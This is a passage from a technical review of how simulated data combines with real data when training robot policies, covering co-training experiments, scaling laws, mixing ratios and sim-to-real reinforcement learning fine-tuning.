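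The same experiment shows that the order of training matters. When Yan and colleagues trained on the simulated recordings first and then fine-tuned on the 200 real ones, success fell from 93.3% to 76.7%, and the advantage from simulation shrank from 20 points to 3, even though the data was the same. Wei and colleagues also found that mixing the two kinds of data worked better than using them one after the other. A team whose simulation advantage disappears after fine-tuning may be losing it because of how it combined the data.

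### A hundred thousand driving scenes

Work on self-driving cars uses the most real data. In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) trained networks that plan a car's path for the next few seconds from camera images. To create simulated data, a program takes a real recording and moves the car off its recorded path, for instance so that it drifts out of its lane. The program then redraws the camera images from the new position and supplies a safe path from there or a score for possible paths.

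The team trained two versions of one planner, with 67 million and 83 million parameters, on 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 real scenes. The gains from adding simulated data did not noticeably narrow as the real data increased. With 10,000 real scenes, simulated data raised the smaller version's benchmark score by 22.4% and the larger version's by 12.1%. In the main experiment, which used all 100,000 real scenes, it raised the smaller version's score from 38.3 to 46.9 (about 22%) and the larger version's from 41.9 to 48.0 (about 15%).

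This result shows that a team that keeps expanding its simulated data along with its real data can keep benefiting from the simulated data, at least up to this size. It doesn't show that a fixed body of simulated data keeps its value, because Tian and colleagues held the ratio of simulated to real data constant. A planner with ten times as many real scenes also had ten times as many simulated ones, and each new recording gave the simulator a new starting point.

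The test was also partly simulated. Its first stage has 244 real scenes, and its second has 4,164 scenes rendered by the same general technique as the training images. With 100,000 real training scenes, adding simulated data raised the smaller planner's score by 5.3 points in the real stage and 7.6 in the rendered stage, and the larger planner's by 2.1 and 6.9. On a second benchmark of 12,146 real scenes, most of them easier, the smaller planner gained 2.3 points and the larger one 0.8. The two planners ended near 85, compared with 90.3 for human drivers. Both benchmarks score a planned path by rules about collisions, lanes, progress and comfort, without a car driving it. The advantage on real images is therefore positive but smaller than the headline figures suggest, and the team varied the real training data only on the partly rendered test.

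### How far more simulated data goes

If simulated data is easy to produce, a team could try to keep the advantage by producing more of it, which works up to a point. With 20 real demonstrations of the cup task in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, success rose from 48% with 20 simulated demonstrations to 85% with 200, but using five times as many added only 10 percentage points. The policy trained with 20 simulated demonstrations did worse than the one trained on real data alone, which reached 65%. The team normally drew 99% of the humanoid's training samples from the simulator, and 20 demonstrations were presumably too few to fill that share usefully. When an arm moved objects from a counter to a sink, increasing the simulated demonstrations from 500 to 10,000 raised success from 53% to 67%.

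In the simulated repeat of the block-pushing task, Wei and colleagues used up to 4,000 simulated demonstrations and saw performance level off. More demonstrations from the target environment raised the plateau. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations from the target environment and 4,000 from the other simulator succeeded in 162 of 200 trials. The results on the real arm are limited but consistent with this. With 2,000 simulated demonstrations, the policy succeeded 14 times when training included 10 real demonstrations and 18 times when it included 50.

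The team also measured how well the policies predicted an operator's actions in recordings they had not trained on. The prediction loss approximately followed

$$L \propto N_s^{-0.332}\,N_r^{-0.397},$$

where $N_s$ is the number of simulated demonstrations and $N_r$ the number from the environment that stood in for the real world. Doubling the simulated data cuts this loss by 21%, and doubling the other data cuts it by 24%. A second measure, the squared error of the predicted actions, depended more on the target data, with exponents of −0.285 and −0.587.

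Because the formula's two terms multiply, it gives the constant-multiplier curve again, which suggests a more durable benefit than the success rates do. Ten times the simulated data has the same effect as about 6.9 times the real data by the first measure and 3.1 times by the second. But the formula gives an infinite loss when there is no simulated data, so it can only compare nonzero amounts of it. The squared error also seemed to level off at the largest simulated datasets.

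Prediction error is also a poor guide to whether a robot will succeed. When Kripner and Straka trained a policy on 100 demonstrations in the chess simulator, its loss on unseen recordings more than doubled after an early low point, while its success rate rose from zero to 10%. Five policies trained on different amounts of data all had action errors between 22 and 24 mm, but their success rates ranged from 8% to 48%. The success rate therefore need not follow a smooth law even if the loss does.

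The point at which more simulated data stops helping depends on the network and on the data. In *SIMSCALE*, one driving planner, which outputs a single path, stopped improving and began to get worse once there was as much simulated data as real. A planner of similar size that can represent several good paths kept improving. Gains also levelled off earlier when the simulated data came from a cautious program that always steered back to the human driver's path than when it came from one that explored other safe paths.

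Adding simulated data can be worse than adding none if the simulated movements don't suit the task. In the two-handed task, the humanoid's success rate fell to nearly zero when simulated data made up 99% of the training mix and showed only one-armed movements. The policy attempted the task with one arm.

### When simulation alone did better

In most of these experiments, the mixture beat either source alone. *Zero-HLM* is an exception. In its tasks, a humanoid walks to a table and puts a banana in a basket, squats to pick up a hat and places it on a cabinet, or closes a door with its foot and then carries a basket to a stool. For each task, the team fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, a pretrained robot model, on several sets of demonstrations and ran 20 real trials.

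| Demonstrations per task | Successes in 60 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 28 | 46.7% |
| 100 simulated | 26 | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated | 40 | 66.7% |
| 100 real and 400 simulated | 28 | 46.7% |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 32 | 53.3% |

A simulated demonstration was about as useful as a real one here, and using eight times as many simulated ones gave better results. Adding the 100 real demonstrations to the 800 simulated ones appears to have made the policy worse, although a difference of 8 successes in 60 trials could be chance. A smaller test gives some reason to think the effect is real. The team recorded 25 real demonstrations with the banana in one part of the table and 25 simulated ones with it in another. In the part covered only by simulation, the policy succeeded in 4 of 5 trials when trained on simulated data alone and in 2 of 5 when trained on both. When the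 team replaced the simulated images with real photographs of the same movements, the policy trained on both sets succeeded in all ten trials across the two parts of the table.

The simulated data was unusually good. The team reconstructed the actual room from smartphone images, used the reconstruction as the background of the simulated camera images, and kept only movements that succeeded under the real robot's controller. For comparison, the team had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generate 100 simulated demonstrations for each of two tasks, starting from the same human examples. Policies trained on Astra's demonstrations succeeded in 4 and 0 of 20 trials on the two tasks, versus 7 and 10 for policies trained on the same number of demonstrations from the team's own method.

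The 800 simulated demonstrations also took longer to produce than the 100 real ones. At the rates in the paper, generating 800 took between 9 and 19 hours per task on eight graphics cards. A person with the robot could have recorded roughly 330 to 570 real demonstrations in those hours, not counting setup, and the real-only policy might have done much better with them. But the computers work unattended, and the simulator can vary the scene easily. When the team moved the robot's starting point, the objects or the targets beyond what the real demonstrations covered, the real-only policy succeeded in 23 of 100 trials, while a policy whose simulated data included such changes succeeded in 69.

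### Very large robot datasets

The experiments on physical robots use little real data by commercial standards. Kripner and Straka's 259 usable demonstrations contain about half an hour of motion, and Yan and colleagues collected their 300 recordings in three hours. ABC-130K, the largest open robot dataset, is more than a thousand times bigger than either. A hundred robots each working eight hours a day would record 100,000 hours in 125 days.

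At that scale, the direct test would be to train a large robot model twice on the same real data, once with simulated data added and once without. None of these teams did this. The comparison between the Allen Institute for AI's simulation-only policy and π0.5 also doesn't show what simulated data would have added to π0.5's own training.

The chess and humanoid experiments come closer, because both started from large pretrained models. They show that simulated demonstrations of a particular task can still help a model already trained on a great deal of other robot data. But their baselines may also have had simulated training. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* lists the first version of GR00T among the models trained on a mixture of simulated and real data. If version N1.7 was also trained this way, the policy with 100 real demonstrations in *Zero-HLM* had some simulated training too, and the comparison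 measures only the value of simulating the task itself.

One result suggests that enough data on a task can completely remove the advantage of pretraining. Kripner and Straka took a version of their model without π0.5's robot pretraining, which used thousands of hours of robot data from other tasks, and trained it on 10,000 simulated chess moves. In the simulator, it succeeded as often as the version with the pretraining. The advantage of simulated pretraining could also disappear once a fleet of robots has recorded enough of its own work, although Kripner and Straka call their experiment a partial test, and it covered one task in simulation.

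Wei and colleagues expect simulated data to stay valuable in most settings. They point out that 150 demonstrations were enough to master pushing a block, while policies for harder tasks often remain far from perfect after thousands. If they are right, 100,000 hours may be enough for a robot that packs the same bottles every day but too little for one that works in unfamiliar kitchens. The driving results are consistent with this, since rare and dangerous situations stay scarce even in a large collection of ordinary driving.

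The table compares how the advantage changed in each experiment. The last column gives the curve that fits best, though at least one other curve is also consistent with the data in every experiment.

| Study and task | Real data | Advantage with least real data | Advantage with most real data | Closest curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, pushing a block | 10 to 150 demonstrations | 60 points | About 0, with real-only success at 20 of 20 | Fixed head start |
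| Kripner and Straka, chess moves | 32 to 256 demonstrations | 28 points (64 at 128) | 16 to 48 points | Fixed head start or constant multiplier, after an initial rise |
| *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, four pairs of containers | 40 to 400 demonstrations | Positive | Positive (40 points at 200) | Constant multiplier or higher final level |
| *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, closing a door | 50 to 100 demonstrations | 90 points | At most 20 points | Fixed head start |
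| Yan and colleagues, moving an object in the hand | 100 to 300 recordings | 17 points (average of five objects) | About 20 points (one object) | Higher final level |
| Tian and colleagues, driving | 10,000 to 100,000 scenes | 22% and 12% of the score | 22% and 15% of the score | None, because the simulated data grew too |
| *Zero-HLM*, humanoid tasks | 100 demonstrations | 7 points | Same single size | None, with only one size |

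## Why simulated data loses value, and when it does not

In several of these experiments, simulated training helped about as much as a fixed number of extra real demonstrations. A simple estimation problem gives the same result. Suppose a robot must learn how far a block slides after a standard push. Each real push gives a measurement with variance $s^2$, so the average of $n$ pushes has variance $s^2/n$. A simulator gives a precise answer that is always off by the same amount, $b$, perhaps because its friction is too low.

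### A noisy average and a biased simulator

The robot can blend the two answers, giving the simulator a weight $w$ and the real average the rest. The mean squared error of the blend is

$$w^2 b^2 + (1-w)^2\,\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

The first term comes from the simulator's bias and the second from the noise in the real measurements. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight and the error at that weight:

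$$w^* = \frac{s^2/n}{s^2/n + b^2}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{s^2}{n + s^2/b^2}.$$

With $s = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the results are:

| Real samples | Best weight on the simulator | Error without the simulator | Error with the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

The simulator cuts the error by a factor of 11 when the robot has 10 real samples, but by only a tenth when it has 1,000. At every $n$, though, the error with the simulator equals the error from $n + s^2/b^2$ real samples alone, so the simulator gives the robot a fixed head start of $s^2/b^2 = 100$ real samples. Halving the simulator's bias would raise the head start to 400.

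Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, analyse a more general version, in which the substitute data is also noisy and limited. At the best weight, substitute data always reduces the expected error, though the gain is tiny when the bias is large. The best weight depends on the bias, which a team doesn't know in advance, so Jain and colleagues suggest trying several weights and checking each on real data held back from training.

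Giving simulated data too much weight can produce a larger error than using no simulator. If the robot keeps the 91% weight that was best for 10 real samples, its error at 1,000 samples is 0.0083, eight times the error from real data alone. Pooling a million simulated samples with the 1,000 real ones, with every sample counted equally, gives an error of about 0.01. In an experiment on classifying film reviews, Jain and colleagues found that adding unweighted reviews from a different website could make the classifier worse, while a weighted mixture did better than either source alone.

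They also propose a scaling law for harder learning problems. With unlimited substitute data, it reduces to

$$\text{error} = w^2 B + (1-w)^{2\beta}\,E(n), \qquad E(n) \propto n^{-\beta},$$

where $B$ is the error from training on substitute data alone and $E(n)$ the error from real data alone, both measured above the lowest achievable error. The sliding block is the case $\beta = 1$. When $\beta$ is smaller, so that learning from real data is slower, the number of real samples saved grows roughly as $n^{1-\beta}$ once $n$ is large. With $\beta = 0.5$, a hundred times as much real data makes the saving about ten times bigger. The benefit then lies between a fixed head start and a constant multiplier, which may be part of the reason the robot experiments fit neither curve cleanly.

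The block problem leaves out a lot. It has a single quantity, while a policy must act in many situations that real data covers unevenly. It keeps the bias fixed, although engineers can use real trials to correct a simulator. It also combines two finished estimates with one weight, whereas a network learns from both sources at once and can treat them differently in different situations. And a lower error doesn't guarantee more successes, as Kripner and Straka found with chess moves.

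### Situations that real data misses

Uneven coverage in the real data is probably the main reason simulated data can keep its value. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 real pushes, only one of them on a wet table. The simulator barely helps any more on dry tables, but on wet ones it cuts the error from 1 to about 0.01. After 100,000 pushes in the same proportions, 100 are on wet tables, and the simulator still halves the error there. If the robot has never pushed anything on a wet table, the simulator is its only source of data for that condition.

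Working robots collect data in much this way, since they mostly record their ordinary jobs. The lasting gains in the driving study by Tian and colleagues may be an example, because the simulation put the car in positions human drivers rarely get into.

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* tested coverage directly. In one test, a robot arm had to move new objects from a counter to a sink. Some were new examples of familiar kinds, and others belonged to eight new kinds, including a carrot, a ladle and a sponge. The humanoid, which had real data on only one cup, had to move other cups and new objects. For a second test, the team removed the real demonstrations in which the object started in the middle of the work area, but kept simulated demonstrations that covered the whole area. They then tested the policies with objects placed in the middle.

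| Robot and test | Real data only | Real and simulated data | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, familiar conditions | 44% | 67% | 23 points |
| Arm, new objects | 33% | 50% | 17 points |
| Arm, new positions | 11% | 28% | 17 points |
| Humanoid, familiar conditions | 65% | 95% | 30 points |
| Humanoid, new objects | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| Humanoid, new positions | 43% | 100% | 57 points |

The humanoid results fit the coverage explanation well, since the advantage of simulated data roughly doubled when the robot faced conditions missing from its real data. On the arm, the advantage was slightly smaller in new conditions than in familiar ones. For new objects, this is probably because the arm's real demonstrations already included 13 objects of nine kinds, so another object was less unfamiliar. That doesn't explain the result for new positions, where the arm did badly even with simulated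 data.

A stacking task gives some evidence about how long the benefit lasts. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) varied the number of real demonstrations from 8 to 160 and tested a two-armed robot in conditions that its training data did not cover. At every size, a policy pretrained on simulated data and recordings of people beat one trained only on real demonstrations. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two sources, but in another experiment adding more of either one improved performance, and the improvement had not levelled off at 500 recordings.

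Wei and colleagues looked for the same mechanism inside a single policy. They trained it to push a block with 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations, then ran it on the real robot. For each short sequence of actions it chose, they found the three most similar examples in the training data. Most were real, despite the larger number of simulated demonstrations, and the simulated ones appeared in stretches during the run. When they ran the policy in the simulator, most of the nearest examples were simulated. They suggest that the policy relies on real data where it can and uses simulated data to fill the gaps. That would also explain why the benefit of adding simulated data levels off, since more of it adds little once the gaps are filled. The analysis covers only one run in each environment, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

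### How a policy combines the two sources

A policy can fill gaps this way only if it gives simulated data more weight in some situations than in others. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives how this happens in a diffusion policy, a common type of robot controller. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded actions, and the network learns to remove it. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an action remains. At each step, the network estimates the score, which is the direction to move the noisy action to make it more like the actions in the training data.

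Let $u$ be the simulated share. For a noisy action $a$ and an observation $o$, the score that minimizes the training error is

$$\text{score}(a,o) = \hat w\,\text{score}_{\text{real}}(a,o) + (1-\hat w)\,\text{score}_{\text{sim}}(a,o),$$

$$\hat w = \frac{(1-u)\,p_{\text{real}}(a,z)}{(1-u)\,p_{\text{real}}(a,z) + u\,p_{\text{sim}}(a,z)}.$$

Here $z$ is the network's internal representation of the observation, and $p_{\text{real}}(a,z)$ measures how densely the real training examples cluster around that action and representation. If 90% of the training samples are simulated, real data gets a weight of 10% where real and simulated examples are equally dense, and 92% where real examples are 100 times denser. The policy can therefore follow real data closely in familiar situations even though most of its training samples came from the simulator.

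The weight on real data depends on how the network represents observations, and Lei and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the disjoint case, real and simulated observations form completely separate clusters, so there are no simulated examples near a real observation. The weight on real data is then close to 1, and the policy gains nothing from the simulator. In the overlapping case, the network represents both kinds of observation identically. The policy then can't distinguish the two environments, so where the correct actions differ its output varies between them, and the simulated data makes it perform worse. Simulated data is useful in the third case, structured alignment, in which matching real and simulated situations lie close together but remain distinguishable. Simulated examples can then guide the policy where real ones are sparse, while real examples dominate elsewhere.

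Lei and colleagues produced all three in a small experiment. They trained a network to map three numbers to two, using about 3,000 samples from a source and about 30 from a target, which covered only part of the target's range. They varied the distance between source and target along one of the three inputs. When the two were far apart, the network mostly memorized the 30 target samples. When they overlapped, its outputs scattered between them. At an intermediate distance, it reproduced the target well, even where it had no target samples.

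Differences in alignment explained about 50% of the variation in the network's error, and the mixing ratio explained about 20%. In the disjoint and overlapping cases, changing the ratio made almost no difference. These percentages depend on the distances and ratios the researchers tested, so they don't apply directly to robots. But they suggest that a robotics team can't make up for a badly matched simulator just by changing how much simulated data it uses.

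The two factors are hard to separate in a real policy because the mixing ratio also affects how the network represents its observations. Lei and colleagues trained policies on three tasks (fitting a nut, hanging up a mug and putting a mug away), each with 50 real demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones. They also ran versions in which a second simulator stood in for the real world. In most settings, policies succeeded more often when the network represented real and simulated observations more similarly, with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Training the network to push these representations apart lowered average success in the simulator-only version from 52% to 47%, which is direct evidence that similar representations help, though the effect is small.

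The disjoint case might also help explain why mixing 100 real demonstrations with 800 simulated ones in *Zero-HLM* did not beat simulation alone. If the policy learned to treat real images as a separate category, it would have relied mostly on the 100 real demonstrations when it ran on the robot and gained little from the simulated ones. A policy trained only on simulated data could not have learned to separate the two.

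### Telling simulation from reality

If a simulator's physics differs from the real world's, co-training works better when the policy can tell the two apart. Wei and colleagues tested this with two simulators, one standing in for reality. When they made the images identical but left the physics different, the policy did slightly worse than when the images differed a little. Giving the policy an extra input that labelled the environment restored the lost performance. When they made the physics identical too, matching the images helped.

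The same push moves the block differently under different physics, so the policy needs different actions in the two environments. Without information about which environment it is in, it has to compromise between them. Lei and colleagues found something similar when they changed the mass, friction and size of objects but kept their appearance almost the same. On two of their three tasks, policies did worse than when the appearance changed as well. In this setting, closer alignment sometimes went with lower success.

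Co-trained policies seem to learn to distinguish real from simulated scenes without a label. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a policy's internal activity whether a scene was real or simulated. Across four policies, the probes were right 100% of the time at the stage where the network encodes its observations, and 74% to 93% of the time at the last layer before the action. Lei and colleagues' probes were also almost always right, even for policies whose real and simulated representations looked well aligned.

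The early layers unsurprisingly contain this information, since the images look different. Its presence in the last layer suggests that the policy uses it, because a network can discard information that isn't useful for the task, but a probe can't prove this. The experiment with the added label is better evidence, because the label changed how often the policy succeeded.

A policy that can tell simulated data from real data may also do better than the block problem allows. Suppose simulated blocks always slide 10% too far. The policy can learn this where it has both kinds of data, then apply the same correction in situations it has seen only in simulation. The small network in Lei and colleagues' experiment did roughly this. In the region with no target samples, it shifted its outputs towards the target instead of copying the other source. The correction can fail if the simulator's error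 is different in the new situation, for instance if its error on wet tables can't be predicted from its error on dry ones. A policy that can tell the two kinds of data apart may also behave differently in a simulated test than on the robot.

Lei and colleagues then tried to get both properties at once. They gave the policy a label for the environment and trained the rest of its representation to look the same in simulation and the real world. With the best of three mixing ratios chosen for each task, this policy succeeded in 63 of 90 trials on the real arm, compared with 46 for ordinary co-training and 25 for real data alone. Choosing the best ratio inflates the results of both co-training methods equally.

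### Which simulator errors cost most

Wei and colleagues changed one feature of the simulator at a time and measured the effect on a policy trained with 2,000 simulated demonstrations and 50 from the environment that stood in for reality. They shifted or randomized colours, moved the camera, moved the block's centre of mass, used demonstrations that pushed the block to the wrong place, and replaced the block with other objects. Performance was most sensitive to errors in the physics and the task, and least sensitive to a constant shift in colour.

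The policy performed 15.5% better with no physics difference than with the smallest difference tested. Increasing the difference from there, by moving the centre of mass up to 6 cm in a block 16.5 cm long, reduced performance less than introducing the smallest difference did. As the team notes, colour shifts and centre-of-mass shifts have no common scale, so the ranking partly reflects how large the team made each error.

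The importance of accurate simulated physics also depends on the task. A small error in the contact can send a pushed block somewhere else because the block is free to turn and slide, while a hand that closes around a cup holds it despite some error in friction. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, the humanoid succeeded at moving a cup 95% of the time with or without tuned physics, though that left little room to improve. The position of the simulated camera clearly mattered. Using the simulator's default camera, which was 36 cm and 60 degrees away from a rough match, lowered success to 70%. On the arm, the default cameras lowered it from 67% to 56%.

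Visual errors in simulated data seem to matter less as the amount of data grows. The same team used a video-generating model to make the simulated images more realistic. With 20 real and 20 simulated demonstrations of the cup task, this raised success from 48% to 70%. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations, success was 95% with or without the added realism. Simulated data for the wrong task can't be fixed this way, as the humanoid trained mostly on one-armed movements showed.

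A simulator can also get the details of a movement wrong but the overall plan right. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train better policies on the same simulated pushing data. A diffusion policy settles the general path of a movement in the early, noisy steps and the fine details in the last ones. The simulated demonstrations push the block along sensible paths, but their contact physics is wrong. So the team trained on them only at high noise levels and used the 50 target demonstrations at every level. The resulting policies succeeded in 87% to 93.5% of 200 trials, and all beat the best policy from ordinary co-training. Also using the simulated data for the finest details brought no improvement.

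Another experiment in that project may show which part of the benefit fades first. A robot cleared objects from a table after training on its own demonstrations and a large collection of recordings from other real robots. Using those recordings to learn fine details seemed to help when the robot had 50 demonstrations of its own but not when it had 150, though even then the recordings still helped with the broader plan. The team suspects that 150 demonstrations were enough for the robot to learn the details from its own data. If simulated data behaves the same way, it will stop helping with the details of a grip well before it stops helping the robot decide what to do. But the recordings came from real robots rather than simulation, and each policy had only 20 trials.

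### How much simulated data to use

In the block problem, the best weight on the simulator falls from 91% to 9% as real samples increase from 10 to 1,000. The best share of simulated data for training a policy should also fall as real data grows, but probably more slowly, because the policy can give real data more weight than its share of the training samples. Wei and colleagues give another reason for the fall. A policy trained mostly on a few real demonstrations tends to memorize them. Simulated data prevents this, but memorizing is less of a danger when there are many real demonstrations.

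When real data is scarce, the best share of simulated data can be very high. With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of the cup task, *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* got its best results with a simulated share of 99%, and an even split was clearly worse. But raising the share to 99.5% or more cut success from 95% to as low as 60%. Wei and colleagues also saw performance drop sharply as the real share approached zero, so even a few real samples help a lot.

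Lei and colleagues offer a rule for narrowing the search. With $N$ real demonstrations and more than five times as many simulated ones, $M$, they recommend a simulated share between

$$1 - \sqrt{N/M} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{M}{N+M}.$$

The upper end of the recommended range is the share of simulated data a team gets by pooling all its demonstrations. For 3,000 simulated demonstrations, the range is 94% to 99.7% with 10 real demonstrations, 87% to 98% with 50, and 59% to 86% with 500. In the paper's simulated experiments with other dataset sizes, the best share always fell within the recommended range, though the paper uses a different upper limit on the real share when the two datasets are closer in size.

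The rule is only a starting point. For the block-pushing task with 50 target and 2,000 simulated demonstrations, it recommends 84% to 98% simulated data, but *Ambient Diffusion Policy* found that 75% worked best among the shares it compared. Lei and colleagues do advise using less simulated data when the simulator is a poor match, and contact errors matter a great deal in pushing. The rule depends only on the ratio of the two datasets, so the recommended share stays the same if a team expands its simulated data in proportion to its real data.

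## Reinforcement learning on the robot after training in simulation

When a policy learns from demonstrations, a team can give it the same real data whether or not it was first trained in simulation. In reinforcement learning, the robot collects its own data, so what it can already do affects what it learns next. An arm that can already bring a peg to a hole uses its real trials to practice insertion, while an arm that moves at random mostly gathers data about empty space.

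A robot can carry several things over from the simulator. The policy gives it a useful starting behaviour, but may also lock it into a habit that works only in simulation. The value function, which estimates the reward still to come, can be used to judge after every step whether the robot is getting closer to success, but if it overrates a bad action, training will push the policy towards that action. Stored simulated experience can steady the first updates, when there are few real trials, but it also keeps errors in the simulator's physics in the training data. The robot can also reuse a way of exploring, such as trying different ways of pushing an object, which helps if the pushes produce informative contact on the real robot.

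### Peg insertion in 2020

In *Variable Compliance Control for Robotic Peg-in-Hole Assembly*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) trained an industrial arm to insert a block into a hole with 1 mm of clearance. When it learned from scratch on the real robot, the arm needed at least 50,000 control steps to succeed most of the time. After 500,000 steps in simulation, it needed fewer than 5,000 real steps. At the team's training speed, the 45,000 real steps saved amount to only about an hour of robot time, while the simulated training took about five hours.

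After training, the team ran each policy 20 times under several conditions:

| Test condition | Real training only | Simulated training only | Simulated, then real training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same setup as in real training | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Loosely held block and soft surface | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Estimated hole position wrong by 5 mm | 35% | 40% | 60% |
| Estimated hole angle wrong by 5 degrees | 50% | 30% | 100% |

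In the familiar setup, simulation saved time but did not raise the final success rate. It did cut the time per insertion from 5.5 seconds to 3.3. In the other conditions, it raised the success rate by 25 to 60 points. As with demonstrations, the likely reason is that simulation covered a wider range of conditions, since the simulator had varied the stiffness of the materials and the error in the hole's estimated position. More varied real training might have closed much of the gap. Simulation alone can't explain the last row, where the policy trained both in simulation and on the robot did far better than either of the others.

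### The downward spiral

Training on the real robot can also destroy what a policy learned in simulation. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 100 real training runs on three robots. An arm used a camera to find and lift a cube, a four-legged robot followed speed commands, and a small race car parked at a marked spot. All three policies did well in simulation and worse on the real robots. The arm reached the cube but often failed to lift it, and the car overshot its target. The four-legged robot's gap was partly deliberate, because the team had limited the speeds it practised in simulation.

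Simulated scores didn't always reveal which policy would transfer well. The team trained one walking policy in 128 randomized copies of the simulator and another in 8,192. The two policies scored about the same in simulation, but on the robot the first was less stable and earned significantly less reward. The second worked well without any real-world training.

When the team continued training on the robot with common default settings, performance often fell. The algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that a value network rates highly. Those ratings can be badly wrong on the real robot, because the same action has different effects than in simulation and leads to states that were rare there.

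If the value network overrates hard braking on a floor where the car's tyres skid, the policy brakes hard more often. The car then skids into states where the estimates are even less reliable, and the next update makes the policy worse still. As and colleagues call this the downward spiral. They reproduced it in a simulated race car by changing the physics slightly. The value network increasingly overestimated future rewards as the car's score fell.

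Their analysis asks how far an inaccurate value network can distort one policy update. Let $e$ be the difference between the value network's current parameters and those it would settle on if it could fully adapt to the current data and policy. The program updates the value network $M$ times before each policy update. Then, approximately,

$$\|\theta - \theta^{*}\| \le \beta\,c\,q^{M}\,\|e\|,$$

where $\theta$ is the policy's parameters after the update and $\theta^{*}$ is what they would have been with a fully adapted value network. The policy's learning rate is $\beta$, and $c$ measures how strongly errors in the value network affect the policy. The factor $q$, which is below 1, is the largest fraction of the error that can remain after one update of the value network.

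The move from simulator to robot makes $e$ large. If $q$ is 0.9, a single value update leaves up to 90% of the error when the policy changes, while 20 updates leave at most about 12%. A lower learning rate also reduces the distortion, but it shrinks the useful part of the update by the same proportion. It probably helps mainly by slowing changes in the policy, so the value network needs smaller corrections to stay accurate.

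This bound limits the damage from one update but doesn't guarantee that the policy improves. It also assumes that the value network is already close to its target, which is least plausible just after the transfer, when the spiral begins. Because the spiral starts early, unlike ossification, a team could measure a large simulation advantage before real training and none a few trials later. Better training settings would have preserved the advantage.

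### Retained data, warm starts and slower updates

As and colleagues tested three remedies, with three repetitions of each experiment. One was to keep training on old data. They did four training runs in sequence on each robot. The first used only its own real data, and each later run also replayed recordings from the earlier ones. The old recordings made up half of the training samples at first and none by the end. Robots learned faster and more reliably as the stock of old recordings grew.

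Those recordings came from the real robots, so they show the value of reusing experience in general. In a separate experiment, the team replayed data from the simulator and reduced its share from half to zero over five episodes, which also made learning faster and more stable. The schedule resembles the falling simulator weight in the sliding-block calculation, although that weight never reaches zero. On the arm and the car, training worked whether old data initially made up 10% or 90% of the samples. Using more new data early led to better performance but less stable training.

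A team that no longer has the simulated data can use a warm start instead. The robot first runs the simulator-trained policy unchanged to collect a reasonable amount of real data for the first updates. The arm did this for 20 episodes, and the four-legged robot and the car did it for five. Without a warm start, the performance of those two robots dropped noticeably early in training, while the arm learned well either way.

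Slower policy updates made the most consistent difference. The team updated the policy once for every 20 updates of the value network and gave the policy a much lower learning rate. When they updated both networks equally often and at the same learning rate, none of the three robots improved, even with a warm start. They changed the frequency and the learning rate together, so it isn't possible to tell from the runs on the real robots how much each contributed.

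With slower updates, the arm lifted the cube almost every time after about ten minutes of training, including the time to reset the scene. The team also found that ordinary software mistakes could cause unlearning, such as loading the saved value network without the slowly updated copy that the algorithm uses to compute its training targets. The study compares ways to continue training a policy that was first trained in simulation. It doesn't compare training with and without simulation, so it doesn't measure the simulation advantage. But it shows that a team can lose that advantage through its training settings alone.

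### Keeping the simulator's idea of progress

Another approach is to keep only the parts of the simulated training that are likely to be right. A simulator may get the impact of a hammer on a nail badly wrong, but it is still true that the hammer has to move towards the nail. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, use the simulator's value function, $V_{\text{sim}}$, to reward such progress on the real robot:

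$$\bar r = r + \gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s).$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $s$ the current state, $s'$ the next one and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The robot also looks only $H$ steps ahead and leaves everything later to the simulator's estimate. In effect, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V_{\text{sim}}(s_H)\right].$$

With $H=1$, the robot looks for a single action that leads to a state with a higher simulated value. With a larger $H$, it relies more on real rewards. The simulated values indicate which states to aim for, and the robot learns how to reach them from real trials.

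A pendulum with a motor shows why this can work. If the real pendulum has friction that the simulator leaves out, the motor can cancel it with extra torque. Every motion from the simulator is then still possible, though each requires a different action, so the simulator's ranking of states remains useful even though its physics is wrong. The method could fail if the real motor were too weak to provide the extra torque.

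Yin and colleagues express this as a condition. In every state, the robot must have some action for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s')\right] - V_{\text{sim}}(s) \ge -r(s)$$

under the real physics. If this holds and $H$ is small enough, the final policy falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha H + \gamma^H \epsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ is the error in the robot's learned model of the real physics and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the simulator's value function. An earlier bound, which did not assume the condition, had $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma^H)$ in front of $\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H=4$, the multiplier on $\epsilon$ falls from about 24 to just under 1.

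More real data can reduce $\alpha$ but not $\epsilon$, because the value function stays fixed. The simulator could therefore help at first and later hold the policy back, as in the eventual-harm curve. However, the formula is only an upper limit, so the policy may do much better.

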